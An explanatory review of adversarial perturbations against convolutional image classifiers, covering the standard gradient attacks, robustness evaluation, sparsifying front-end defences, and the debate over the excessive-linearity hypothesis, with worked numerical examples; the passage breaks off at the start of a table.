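# Sparsifying and polarizing front ends as defences against adversarial perturbations, and the excessive-linearity hypothesis

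## Adversarial perturbations, convolutional networks and front ends

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the classification of an image by GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, by changing each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that classifiers misread deliberately altered images far more often than images with much stronger random noise.

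Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because their response is nearly linear, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used that explanation to derive defences that filter the image with a front end, a processing layer that every input passes through before reaching the classifier.

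### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a class

A greyscale image enters a network as a list of N numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, say 5 by 5. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies each pixel under it by the matching weight and adds up the products. This produces a new grid of numbers, which are large where the patch of image resembles the filter.

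A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces each negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Max-pooling divides the grid into blocks, commonly 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest number in each. Fully connected layers follow after a few such rounds, and every output in these layers is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class.

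A convolutional network can be quite small. *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), one of the Santa Barbara papers, uses a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The convolutional layers have 32 and 64 filters of size 5 by 5, and each is followed by 2-by-2 max-pooling.

Nearly all of this arithmetic is linear. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, treat the remaining parts as switches: a ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and a max-pooling unit selects one of its inputs. For a given image x every switch has a definite setting, and each logit then collapses into a single weighted sum,

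w_eq(x)ᵀx − b_eq(x),

where w_eq(x) is a list of weights as long as the image and b_eq(x) is one number. This is the locally linear model of the network near x. Another image sets the switches differently and so has other weights.

### The attacker's problem and its budget

Write θ for the network's weights, y for the true class and e for the perturbation. The attacker's task is to

maximize L(θ, x + e, y) over all e in a permitted set S.

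S is nearly always a norm ball, meaning all perturbations whose size, on some measure, is at most the attack budget ε. Three measures are common:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, max |eᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the eᵢ².
- The l1 norm is the total change, the sum of the |eᵢ|.

Limits on the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms permit very different attacks. In a 28 by 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 makes a perturbation of l-infinity size 0.1, l2 size 2.8 and l1 size 78.4. Turning one pixel from black to white makes a perturbation of size 1 in all three norms. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows only the first perturbation, and an l1 budget of 10 allows only the second. A budget ε is meaningful only when its norm is given. For example, the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026)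 uses budgets of 0.01 to 0.3 for l-infinity, 0.1 to 2 for l2 and 1 to 10 for l1. The Santa Barbara front ends address l-infinity attacks.

Any such budget assumes that changes inside the norm ball do not change the true class. It also models real adversaries crudely, since they may rotate an image or put a sticker on an object. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend the norm ball, because a network that fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

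Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and its usual l-infinity budget is 0.3. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories, and Bakiskan and colleagues attack it with a budget of 0.1. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and its usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

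The MNIST budget is much larger than the CIFAR-10 one. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost binary, ink or no ink, so a person can still read a digit after a large change to every pixel. But with a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) raise this objection to an earlier evaluation at 0.7 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

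### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Solving the maximization exactly is usually infeasible for a network of useful size, so the standard attacks approximate it using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. This gradient is a list of N numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, produces the list in a single pass.

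The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. Near x the loss is roughly L(θ, x, y) + eᵀg, where g is the gradient. Under an l-infinity budget the attacker can set each pixel's change independently, so the best choice is to push every pixel the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

e = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. This attack is optimal for a linear two-class classifier, but for a CNN it is only as good as the linear approximation. In 2014, a maxout network (a piecewise linear relative of the ReLU network) misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images attacked with ε = 0.25.

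Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from e₀ = 0 and repeats

eₜ₊₁ = Clip_ε( eₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + eₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Clip_ε cuts each entry back to the range from −ε to ε. A further clip keeps the pixels themselves within their valid range. Computing the gradient afresh at each step matters because switches in the network flip as the image moves, and the locally linear model changes with them.

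Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of the same idea:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity ball Π is just clipping. For an l2 ball it shrinks the perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown longer, and the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. In practice the difference between BIM and PGD lies in the starting point. The PGD attacker begins at a random point in the ball, and in the stronger version restarts from many random points and keeps whichever run succeeds.

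Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. This conjecture was too optimistic about PGD as commonly run. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced serious overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident.

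### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. True robust accuracy would be the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists for an image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and the strongest attack tried gives the tightest bound.

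A network's measured accuracy can depend on the attack even when the perturbation budget is fixed. At a budget of 0.3, one of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps. Its accuracy fell to 90.4% under PGD with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Croce and Hein later built AutoAttack, which combines two improved PGD variants, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and a gradient-free random search. When they ran it on 49 published deterministic models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. AutoAttack counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, the kind of per-image scoring that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had recommended in *Obfuscated Gradients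 Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). It remains the standard evaluation, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable to date.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein compared a verified lower bound of 93.32% with an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies within that narrow range. Such proofs usually require a network designed to allow them. For most defences, including those with front ends, the evidence is that attacks have failed. This evidence is weakest when the defence masks gradients, which makes them useless to the attacker even though adversarial perturbations still exist.

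### Bases and sparse representations

An image can be described as a list of pixel values or as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. An orthonormal basis is a set of N patterns ψ₁, …, ψ_N, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, such that any image x is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weight on pattern ψₖ, called its coefficient, is the inner product ψₖᵀx.

Four pixels in a row are enough for an example. Let x = (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), two bright pixels followed by two dark ones, and take the basis

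ψ₁ = ½ (1, 1, 1, 1)

ψ₂ = ½ (1, 1, −1, −1)

ψ₃ = (1/√2) (1, −1, 0, 0)

ψ₄ = (1/√2) (0, 0, 1, −1).

The coefficients of x are 1.0, 0.8, 0 and 0. All four pixels are non-zero, but two coefficients describe the image completely. The image has a K-sparse representation in this basis, with K = 2, N = 4 and a sparsity level K/N of one half.

This is the Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis. Wavelets are patterns of different sizes and positions, and most are zero outside a small region, as ψ₃ and ψ₄ are here. They suit images because smooth areas produce coefficients near zero and only edges and texture produce large ones. Each pattern in a cosine basis spreads over the whole image. Wavelet representations of real images are only approximately sparse, so discarding the small coefficients loses some detail. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that keeping between 1 and 5% of the coefficients worked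 well on MNIST.

### What the attacker knows about the front end

A front end is a function f applied to the image before classification, so the classifier receives f(x + e) instead of x + e. A sparsifying front end computes the coefficients, keeps the K largest in magnitude, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the image. How much this helps depends on what the attacker knows.

Suppose the classifier behind the front end computes the score wᵀx with w = (3, −1, 1, −1). The four-pixel image above scores 1.8, and an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 wants to lower the score. Without a front end, the best attack is −0.1 · sign(w) = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score to 1.2. This perturbation consists entirely of ψ₃ and ψ₄, so a front end that keeps two coefficients removes it and the score returns to 1.8. But an attacker who knows about the front end would choose a perturbation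 that passes through it, such as (−0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), which consists of ψ₁ and ψ₂ and lowers the score to 1.6. The front end therefore reduces the damage from 0.6 to 0.2, although testing it with only the first attack would suggest that it eliminates the damage.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the first of these attackers, who knows the classifier but not the front end, semi-white-box. The second, who knows both, is white-box. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and must either query the network or compute perturbations on a substitute network and hope they transfer. Transferred perturbations can be considerably weaker. On a CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

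Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, since designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails. Carlini and colleagues apply this assumption strictly and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence to break it. In their view, surviving an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and doesn't indicate how the defence will fare later. A semi-white-box result is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the white-box one.

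### Bottom-up design and adversarial training

The main rival to a front end is adversarial training, that is, training a network on inputs attacked during training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets such a network learns to cope with FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and has no resistance to PGD. They put PGD inside the training loop instead, and stated the aim as

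minimize over θ the average, over training images, of max L(θ, x + e, y) for e in S.

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the attacked images. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can produce a large loss on it. But PGD only estimates that maximum from below, so a small loss under PGD does not guarantee that a stronger attack would fail.

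Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Each update on CIFAR-10 needed seven attack steps, each with its own gradient computation, and Bakiskan and colleagues put the overall slowdown at an order of magnitude. The method also needs large networks; small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. It lowers accuracy on clean images as well. Mądry and colleagues report 87.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The loss is smaller in newer models, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a drop of 4.8 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 when it compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. In return, adversarial training gives the best measured robustness. Nearly all of the strongest defences that Croce and Hein tested were variants of it, and the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the *Auto-ART* experiments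 has a robust accuracy of 70.69% at 8/255.

The Santa Barbara group objects that none of this explains how the network controls a perturbation as it passes through the layers. Their alternative, bottom-up defence designs layers to attenuate perturbations and leaves the training procedure largely conventional. This approach is appealing because a designer can calculate how much of a perturbation gets through. A filter with weights w turns an l-infinity perturbation of size ε into an output change of at most ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, and the designer can choose the filters and the processing after them with that limit in mind.

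The calculation holds only for data with the assumed structure, such as exact sparsity in a known basis, and real images have such structure only approximately. A front end also discards information that the classifier might have used. Bakiskan and colleagues concede that their front end performs worse than adversarial training under attack. A front end can be combined with adversarial training, since it acts on the input while adversarial training changes the weights, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues present their front end as a possible complement to changes in training.

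## Why near-linear behaviour would make small perturbations effective

Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial perturbations in 2013, suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. They pictured the misclassified images as improbable pockets lying densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A test image almost never falls into a pocket, but there is always one nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues took the opposite view. Their excessive-linearity hypothesis has two premises and a conclusion:

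1. When a score is a weighted sum of many inputs, changes too small to notice in any one input can shift the score a long way.
2. Close to a real image, the scores of a trained network are very nearly weighted sums of the pixels.
3. An attacker can therefore shift a trained network's scores far enough to change its answer with a perturbation too small to notice.

Premise 1 involves more than algebra, because a shift only matters if it is large compared with the score it has to overturn, and researchers disagree about when that is the case. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about trained networks.

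### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Suppose a classifier computes the score wᵀx and chooses between two classes according to whether the score is above or below a threshold b. A perturbation e changes the score to wᵀx + wᵀe, so the shift is wᵀe, the sum of the products wᵢeᵢ. An l-infinity budget limits each eᵢ separately, so each product is at most ε|wᵢ|, which it reaches when eᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The worst perturbation and its effect are

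e = ε · sign(w),  wᵀe = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_N|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Suppose a score is linear in N pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker can raise the score by changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or lower it by reversing every change. Either way, the score shifts by εmN, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel changes by more than ε.

A 28-by-28 image has N = 784 pixels. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel can change by up to 0.1, each pixel can shift the score by 0.005, and all of them together can shift it by 3.92. In logistic regression, a shift of that size from −1.96 to 1.96 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 88%.

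Random noise of the same size does far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the shift from an adversarial perturbation. This explains why classifiers tolerate random noise much stronger than the perturbations that fool them, and why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise.

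Goodfellow and colleagues also note that an 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so changes of that size should not affect a classifier's output. In a linear classifier, though, they can add up to a large change in the score if there are enough pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with weights of magnitude 0.05, a change of 1/255 in each input would shift the score by 29.5.

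Linear classifiers do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25.

### When the signal grows along with the perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this algebra that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score wᵀx is also a sum of N terms. If an image has twice as many pixels, and the weights and pixel values are distributed as before, the score and the shift both double and their ratio stays the same. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't explain adversarial examples.

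Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They interpolated between the original pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that maximizes the margin between two classes) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations of l2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases if spread evenly.

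Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker who shifts an image along those weights to the class boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

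The two sides are easier to compare once the condition for a successful attack is written out. The worst perturbation changes the class of x when

ε‖w‖₁ > |wᵀx − b|.

The left side depends only on the size of the weights, while the right side depends on how well they match the image. In the black-and-white problem they match perfectly, and the inequality holds only for ε above 0.5. Weights unrelated to the image are the other extreme. Suppose all 784 pixels in the earlier example have the value 0.5 and the threshold is zero. Weights of magnitude 0.05 with random signs give a score of about 0.7, so a shift of 3.92 is more than enough to change the classification. If all the weights are positive, the score is 19.6 and the same shift can't change the classification. With random signs, the score grows like √N and the shift like N, so larger images are more fragile. With matched weights, both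 grow like N, as Tanay and Griffin say.

A linear score is therefore fragile when much of its weight lies in directions that carry little information about the class, and Premise 1 needs this condition. Tanay and Griffin's theory describes how this can happen. Real images fill only a thin region of the space of all images. A class boundary can separate the two classes within that region and still be tilted so that it lies close to the images, and tilting it along a direction in which the images hardly vary does not reduce accuracy. They found that strong regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, keeps the tilt small, while weak regularization lets the classifier overfit and the boundary tilt. They offer this theory as a replacement for the linear explanation, but for a linear classifier it is better read as explaining when the inequality holds at small ε.

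They also observed a difference that limits what we can learn about deep networks from linear classifiers. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible to people and resemble noise.

### How the gradient scales with image size

The shift εmN grows in proportion to N only if the typical weight m stays fixed. In practice m shrinks as N grows, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Designers initialize a unit's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that the spread of its output doesn't depend on that number. A typical weight is then about 1/√N, the l1 norm of the weights is about N × 1/√N = √N, and the shift is about ε√N.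 With ε = 0.1, the shift is about 2.8 for a 28-by-28 image and 5.6 for a 56-by-56 one. If the weights were fixed at 0.05, it would grow from 3.92 to 15.68.

Vulnerability still increases with image size, because the score of the unperturbed image does not grow at all under this initialization.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the calculation to deep networks, where the l1 norm of the loss gradient takes the place of ‖w‖₁. They prove that at initialization this norm grows like √N in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Wider layers create more paths, but their units have more inputs and so start with smaller weights, which exactly offsets the extra paths. The proof assumes that weights have zero mean and are uncorrelated, that layers are independent, and that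 each ReLU layer switches off half its units independently of the weights. The theorems don't cover networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

None of these assumptions holds after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. After ordinary training, the l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √N, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence, and removed it at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

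This seems to contradict the MNIST experiment, since both teams enlarged images without adding information, but only one found that larger images were easier to attack. The results probably differ because the classifiers arrive at their weights in different ways. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines found almost the same smooth template at both sizes. A convolutional network starts from random weights, and ordinary training does little to remove random components that do not affect the training loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks tend to revert to their initial gradient properties away from the training data. If so, dimension matters because of how people initialize and train networks, and linearity alone would not produce the effect.

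### The locally linear model of a ReLU network

Goodfellow and colleagues first support premise 2 by pointing to how networks are designed. Engineers choose ReLU and maxout units because near-linear units are easy to optimize, and they tune networks of smoother units, such as sigmoids, so that the units operate mostly in their near-linear range.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show where the w_eq and b_eq of the locally linear model come from. Suppose the layer has M units, and unit i has weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ and feeds the output with weight vᵢ. Let the switch sᵢ(x) be 1 if wᵢᵀx − bᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit's output is sᵢ(x)(wᵢᵀx − bᵢ), and the network's output is

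y(x) = Σ vᵢ sᵢ(x)(wᵢᵀx − bᵢ) = w_eq(x)ᵀx − b_eq(x),

where w_eq(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)vᵢwᵢ and b_eq(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)vᵢbᵢ. Deeper networks only add more weighted sums and more switches.

Now add a perturbation e, and write w′_eq and b′_eq for the values at x + e. Subtracting y(x) from y(x + e) gives the split that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use:

y(x + e) − y(x) = w′_eqᵀe + [(w′_eq − w_eq)ᵀx − (b′_eq − b_eq)].

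The term w′_eqᵀe has the same form as the shift of a linear classifier. The bracket contains the effect of units whose switches change. If no switches change, the bracket is zero, and the largest shift an attacker can cause is ε‖w_eq‖₁, as in the linear case.

A single flip has a limited effect because a ReLU's output is continuous. Suppose wᵢᵀx − bᵢ is −0.02, the perturbation raises it by 0.05, and vᵢ is 1. The unit's output rises from 0 to 0.03. In the split, this rise is the sum of 0.05 from the linear term and −0.02 from the bracket. A unit that flips always contributes between zero and the amount it would contribute if it were permanently on. However, many flips together can change the direction of w_eq, and the linear model at x then predicts the output at x + e poorly.

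A unit can't flip if |wᵢᵀx − bᵢ| > |wᵢᵀe|. Premise 2 holds as long as most units satisfy this condition for perturbations of the size an attacker may use.

### Evidence from trained networks

The original evidence for near-linearity is the success of FGSM, which takes a single step based on the gradient and could hardly work if the gradient were misleading over that distance. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST to raise the error of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9%. In the same setting, an ordinarily trained maxout network assigned its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixels.

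"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the logits of a maxout network for one image of a 4 as ε varies from negative to positive values along the FGSM direction. The logits are nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, since moving a little further should then restore the right answer.

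The linear view also helps explain why perturbations transfer between models. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep maxout network and gave the resulting images to a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Averaging over models gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of images designed to fool one member.

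The success of a single step does not show that the linear model is accurate over the whole budget. Experiments by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues at Santa Barbara give some idea of how inaccurate it is. Their attack uses the locally linear model directly. For each wrong class, it subtracts the true class's w_eq from the wrong class's and changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the difference. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest predicted effect. FGSM is less direct because the cross-entropy gradient mixes the weight vectors of all the classes in proportion to their probabilities. The two attacks are the same when there are only two classes.

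They tested both attacks on an undefended four-layer MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 99.31%. At ε = 0.2, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 42.01% and the one-step locally linear attack reduced it to 28.43%. An iterative version of the locally linear attack, which takes many small steps and recomputes w_eq at each one, reduced accuracy to 7.36%, and PGD with 100 random restarts reduced it to 5.12%. A single linear model, computed at the original image, is thus enough to cause about three quarters of the accuracy loss from the iterative version. The rest depends on following the changes in w_eq. An earlier workshop paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), reports a similar advantage over FGSM at ε = 0.25, with 8.87% accuracy under the one-step locally linear attack and 19.45% under FGSM.

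The linear approximation is more accurate at smaller perturbation budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with various gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's loss gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. If curvature had been important, networks with equal gradients could have differed widely in vulnerability. But this budget is only about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the result doesn't show how well the gradient would predict vulnerability at that larger budget.

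Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also counted flips directly. They plotted the percentage of ReLU units in the four-layer network that flip in one step of size 0.01 of the iterative locally linear attack, and in each step of a 1,000-step iterative FGSM attack with a total budget of 0.2. For the second attack, which they ran with their front end in place, they describe the average percentage per step as "relatively small" but give no figure. A small share per step is weak evidence for premise 2, since different units can flip at different steps and the total over an attack may be large. They also suggest that an attacker may do better by using the budget to flip many units at once, for example with PGD's random starting points.

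### What Theorem 3 assumes

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' defence also relies on premise 2. They prove that a sparsifying front end weakens a perturbation by a factor of roughly K/N for linear classifiers, and they extend this to neural networks by arguing that few units flip. Their Theorem 3, which is meant to establish this, states that for perturbations of l-infinity size at most δ, the share of hidden units satisfying |wᵢᵀx − bᵢ| > |wᵢᵀe| tends to 1 with high probability as N grows.

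The theorem treats each unit's weights as independent random numbers with zero mean and a variance that does not shrink as N grows. It scales the image to l2 length 1 and assumes that its largest pixel tends to zero. Under these conditions the filter response wᵢᵀx stays of order one, while ‖wᵢ‖₁ grows in proportion to N. The theorem also requires, for some positive constant C,

δ ≤ |bᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖₁ − C for every unit.

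Rearranging this gives |bᵢ| ≥ (δ + C)‖wᵢ‖₁. The biases must therefore grow in proportion to N, while the filter responses they are compared with stay the same size. For example, let the weights be Gaussian with variance 1, and take δ = 0.001 and C = 0.01. The bias must then be at least 6.9 in magnitude with 784 pixels and at least 690 with 78,400 pixels, while the filter response has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

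With biases this large, the conclusion follows without any probability theory. The response |wᵢᵀx| is at most the largest pixel times ‖wᵢ‖₁, so

|wᵢᵀx − bᵢ| ≥ |bᵢ| − |wᵢᵀx| ≥ (δ + C − ‖x‖_∞)‖wᵢ‖₁.

Once the largest pixel ‖x‖_∞ is below C, the right side exceeds δ‖wᵢ‖₁, the most the perturbation can contribute, so no unit flips. But replacing the image with a different one would not flip any unit either, because the sign of the bias alone decides whether each unit is on. Such a network is a single linear function over the whole dataset, so it could do no more than a linear classifier.

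The assumption requires the biases to be at least C‖wᵢ‖₁ even when δ = 0. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that an iterative attacker uses the budget in small steps, which makes δ small, but a small δ does not remove this requirement. Theorem 3 therefore assumes most of what it is meant to prove, so the support for premise 2 in their networks comes from the experiments.

### Proofs for random networks

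Near-linearity can be proved for networks without large biases if all the weights are random. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units, no biases and a single output, whose sign gives the class. The hidden weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and the output weights are 1/√k or −1/√k at random. The input x has length √d, so a typical pixel has magnitude 1.

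The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output f(x) is of order one, because it is a sum of many terms with random signs. The length of the gradient ∇f(x) is also of order one. The gradient hardly changes within any distance of x that is much smaller than √d. Moving a constant distance along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, is therefore enough to change the output's sign. Up to a constant factor, that distance is 1/√d of the input's length, or 3.6% for 784 pixels.

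The third fact is premise 2 for this model, and its proof for ReLU units depends on counting how many flip. Bubeck and colleagues show that a perturbation of length R, chosen independently of the weights, flips a given unit with probability at most R√(2 log d / d) + 1/d. For R = 1, this bound is 13% with 784 inputs and 1.3% with 150,528. They then bound the gradient's change for all perturbations of that length at once, including those an attacker chooses knowing the weights. This step requires the width to be somewhat greater than d and far less than exponential in d.

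In experiments, Bubeck and colleagues looked for the smallest gradient step that changed the sign of the output, over 10,000 combinations of random networks and random inputs. With one hidden layer, a step within their search range succeeded every time once d and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k to reach 100%. For ReLU networks, they note that their proof would also work with a direction that does not depend on the input, which fits other researchers' discovery of single perturbations that fool a network on many images.

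Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for any fixed number of layers. For a given input, a single gradient step about 1/√d times the input's length changes the sign of the output with high probability. The theorem assumes that the narrowest layer is wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In their proof outline this power is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so the theorem is asymptotic and gives no guarantee for networks of practical size. They also show that depth must be restricted in some way, because a random ReLU network whose number of layers grows like a power of d computes an almost constant function, so there is no other class for an attacker to reach.

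*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of activation functions. It proves that the required perturbation becomes vanishingly small relative to the input, and gives an explicit rate for activations with bounded slope.

Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the linearity hypothesis. The theorems show that ReLU networks can be nearly linear over the distance an attacker needs, with no special assumption about biases, but they also depend on the weights being unrelated to the input. In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) equals ∇f(x)ᵀx, so the distance to the boundary, as a fraction of the input's length, is roughly the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The same thing happens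 with the randomly signed weights in the 784-pixel example, where the pixels' contributions to the score nearly cancel and a small shift can reverse its sign.

Training changes this, since it is meant to make the weights respond to what distinguishes the classes. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training from a random start, and whether trained networks have adversarial examples for the same reason as random ones. The upsampled CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that at least the initial scaling of the gradients persists through ordinary training.

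## Does making a network less linear make it robust?

If near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable, more nonlinear networks should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues drew this inference. They saw a tension between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use nonlinearity to resist perturbations. They hoped better optimization methods would remove this tension.

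Later experiments mostly contradicted the idea that making a network less linear makes it robust. Strongly nonlinear networks resisted simple attacks but failed against better ones, while networks trained to have a more linear loss became more robust. These results make sense once we separate two properties that "excessive linearity" combines. A gradient that hardly changes near the image makes attacks easy to find, while a gradient with a large l1 norm makes them effective.

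### A constant gradient and a large gradient

A single pixel is enough to separate the two. Let t be the change to the pixel, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, and suppose the classifier is right as long as its score is positive. Each of these four scores equals 1 at the original image:

| Score | Slope at t = 0 | Slope within the budget | Lowest score within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
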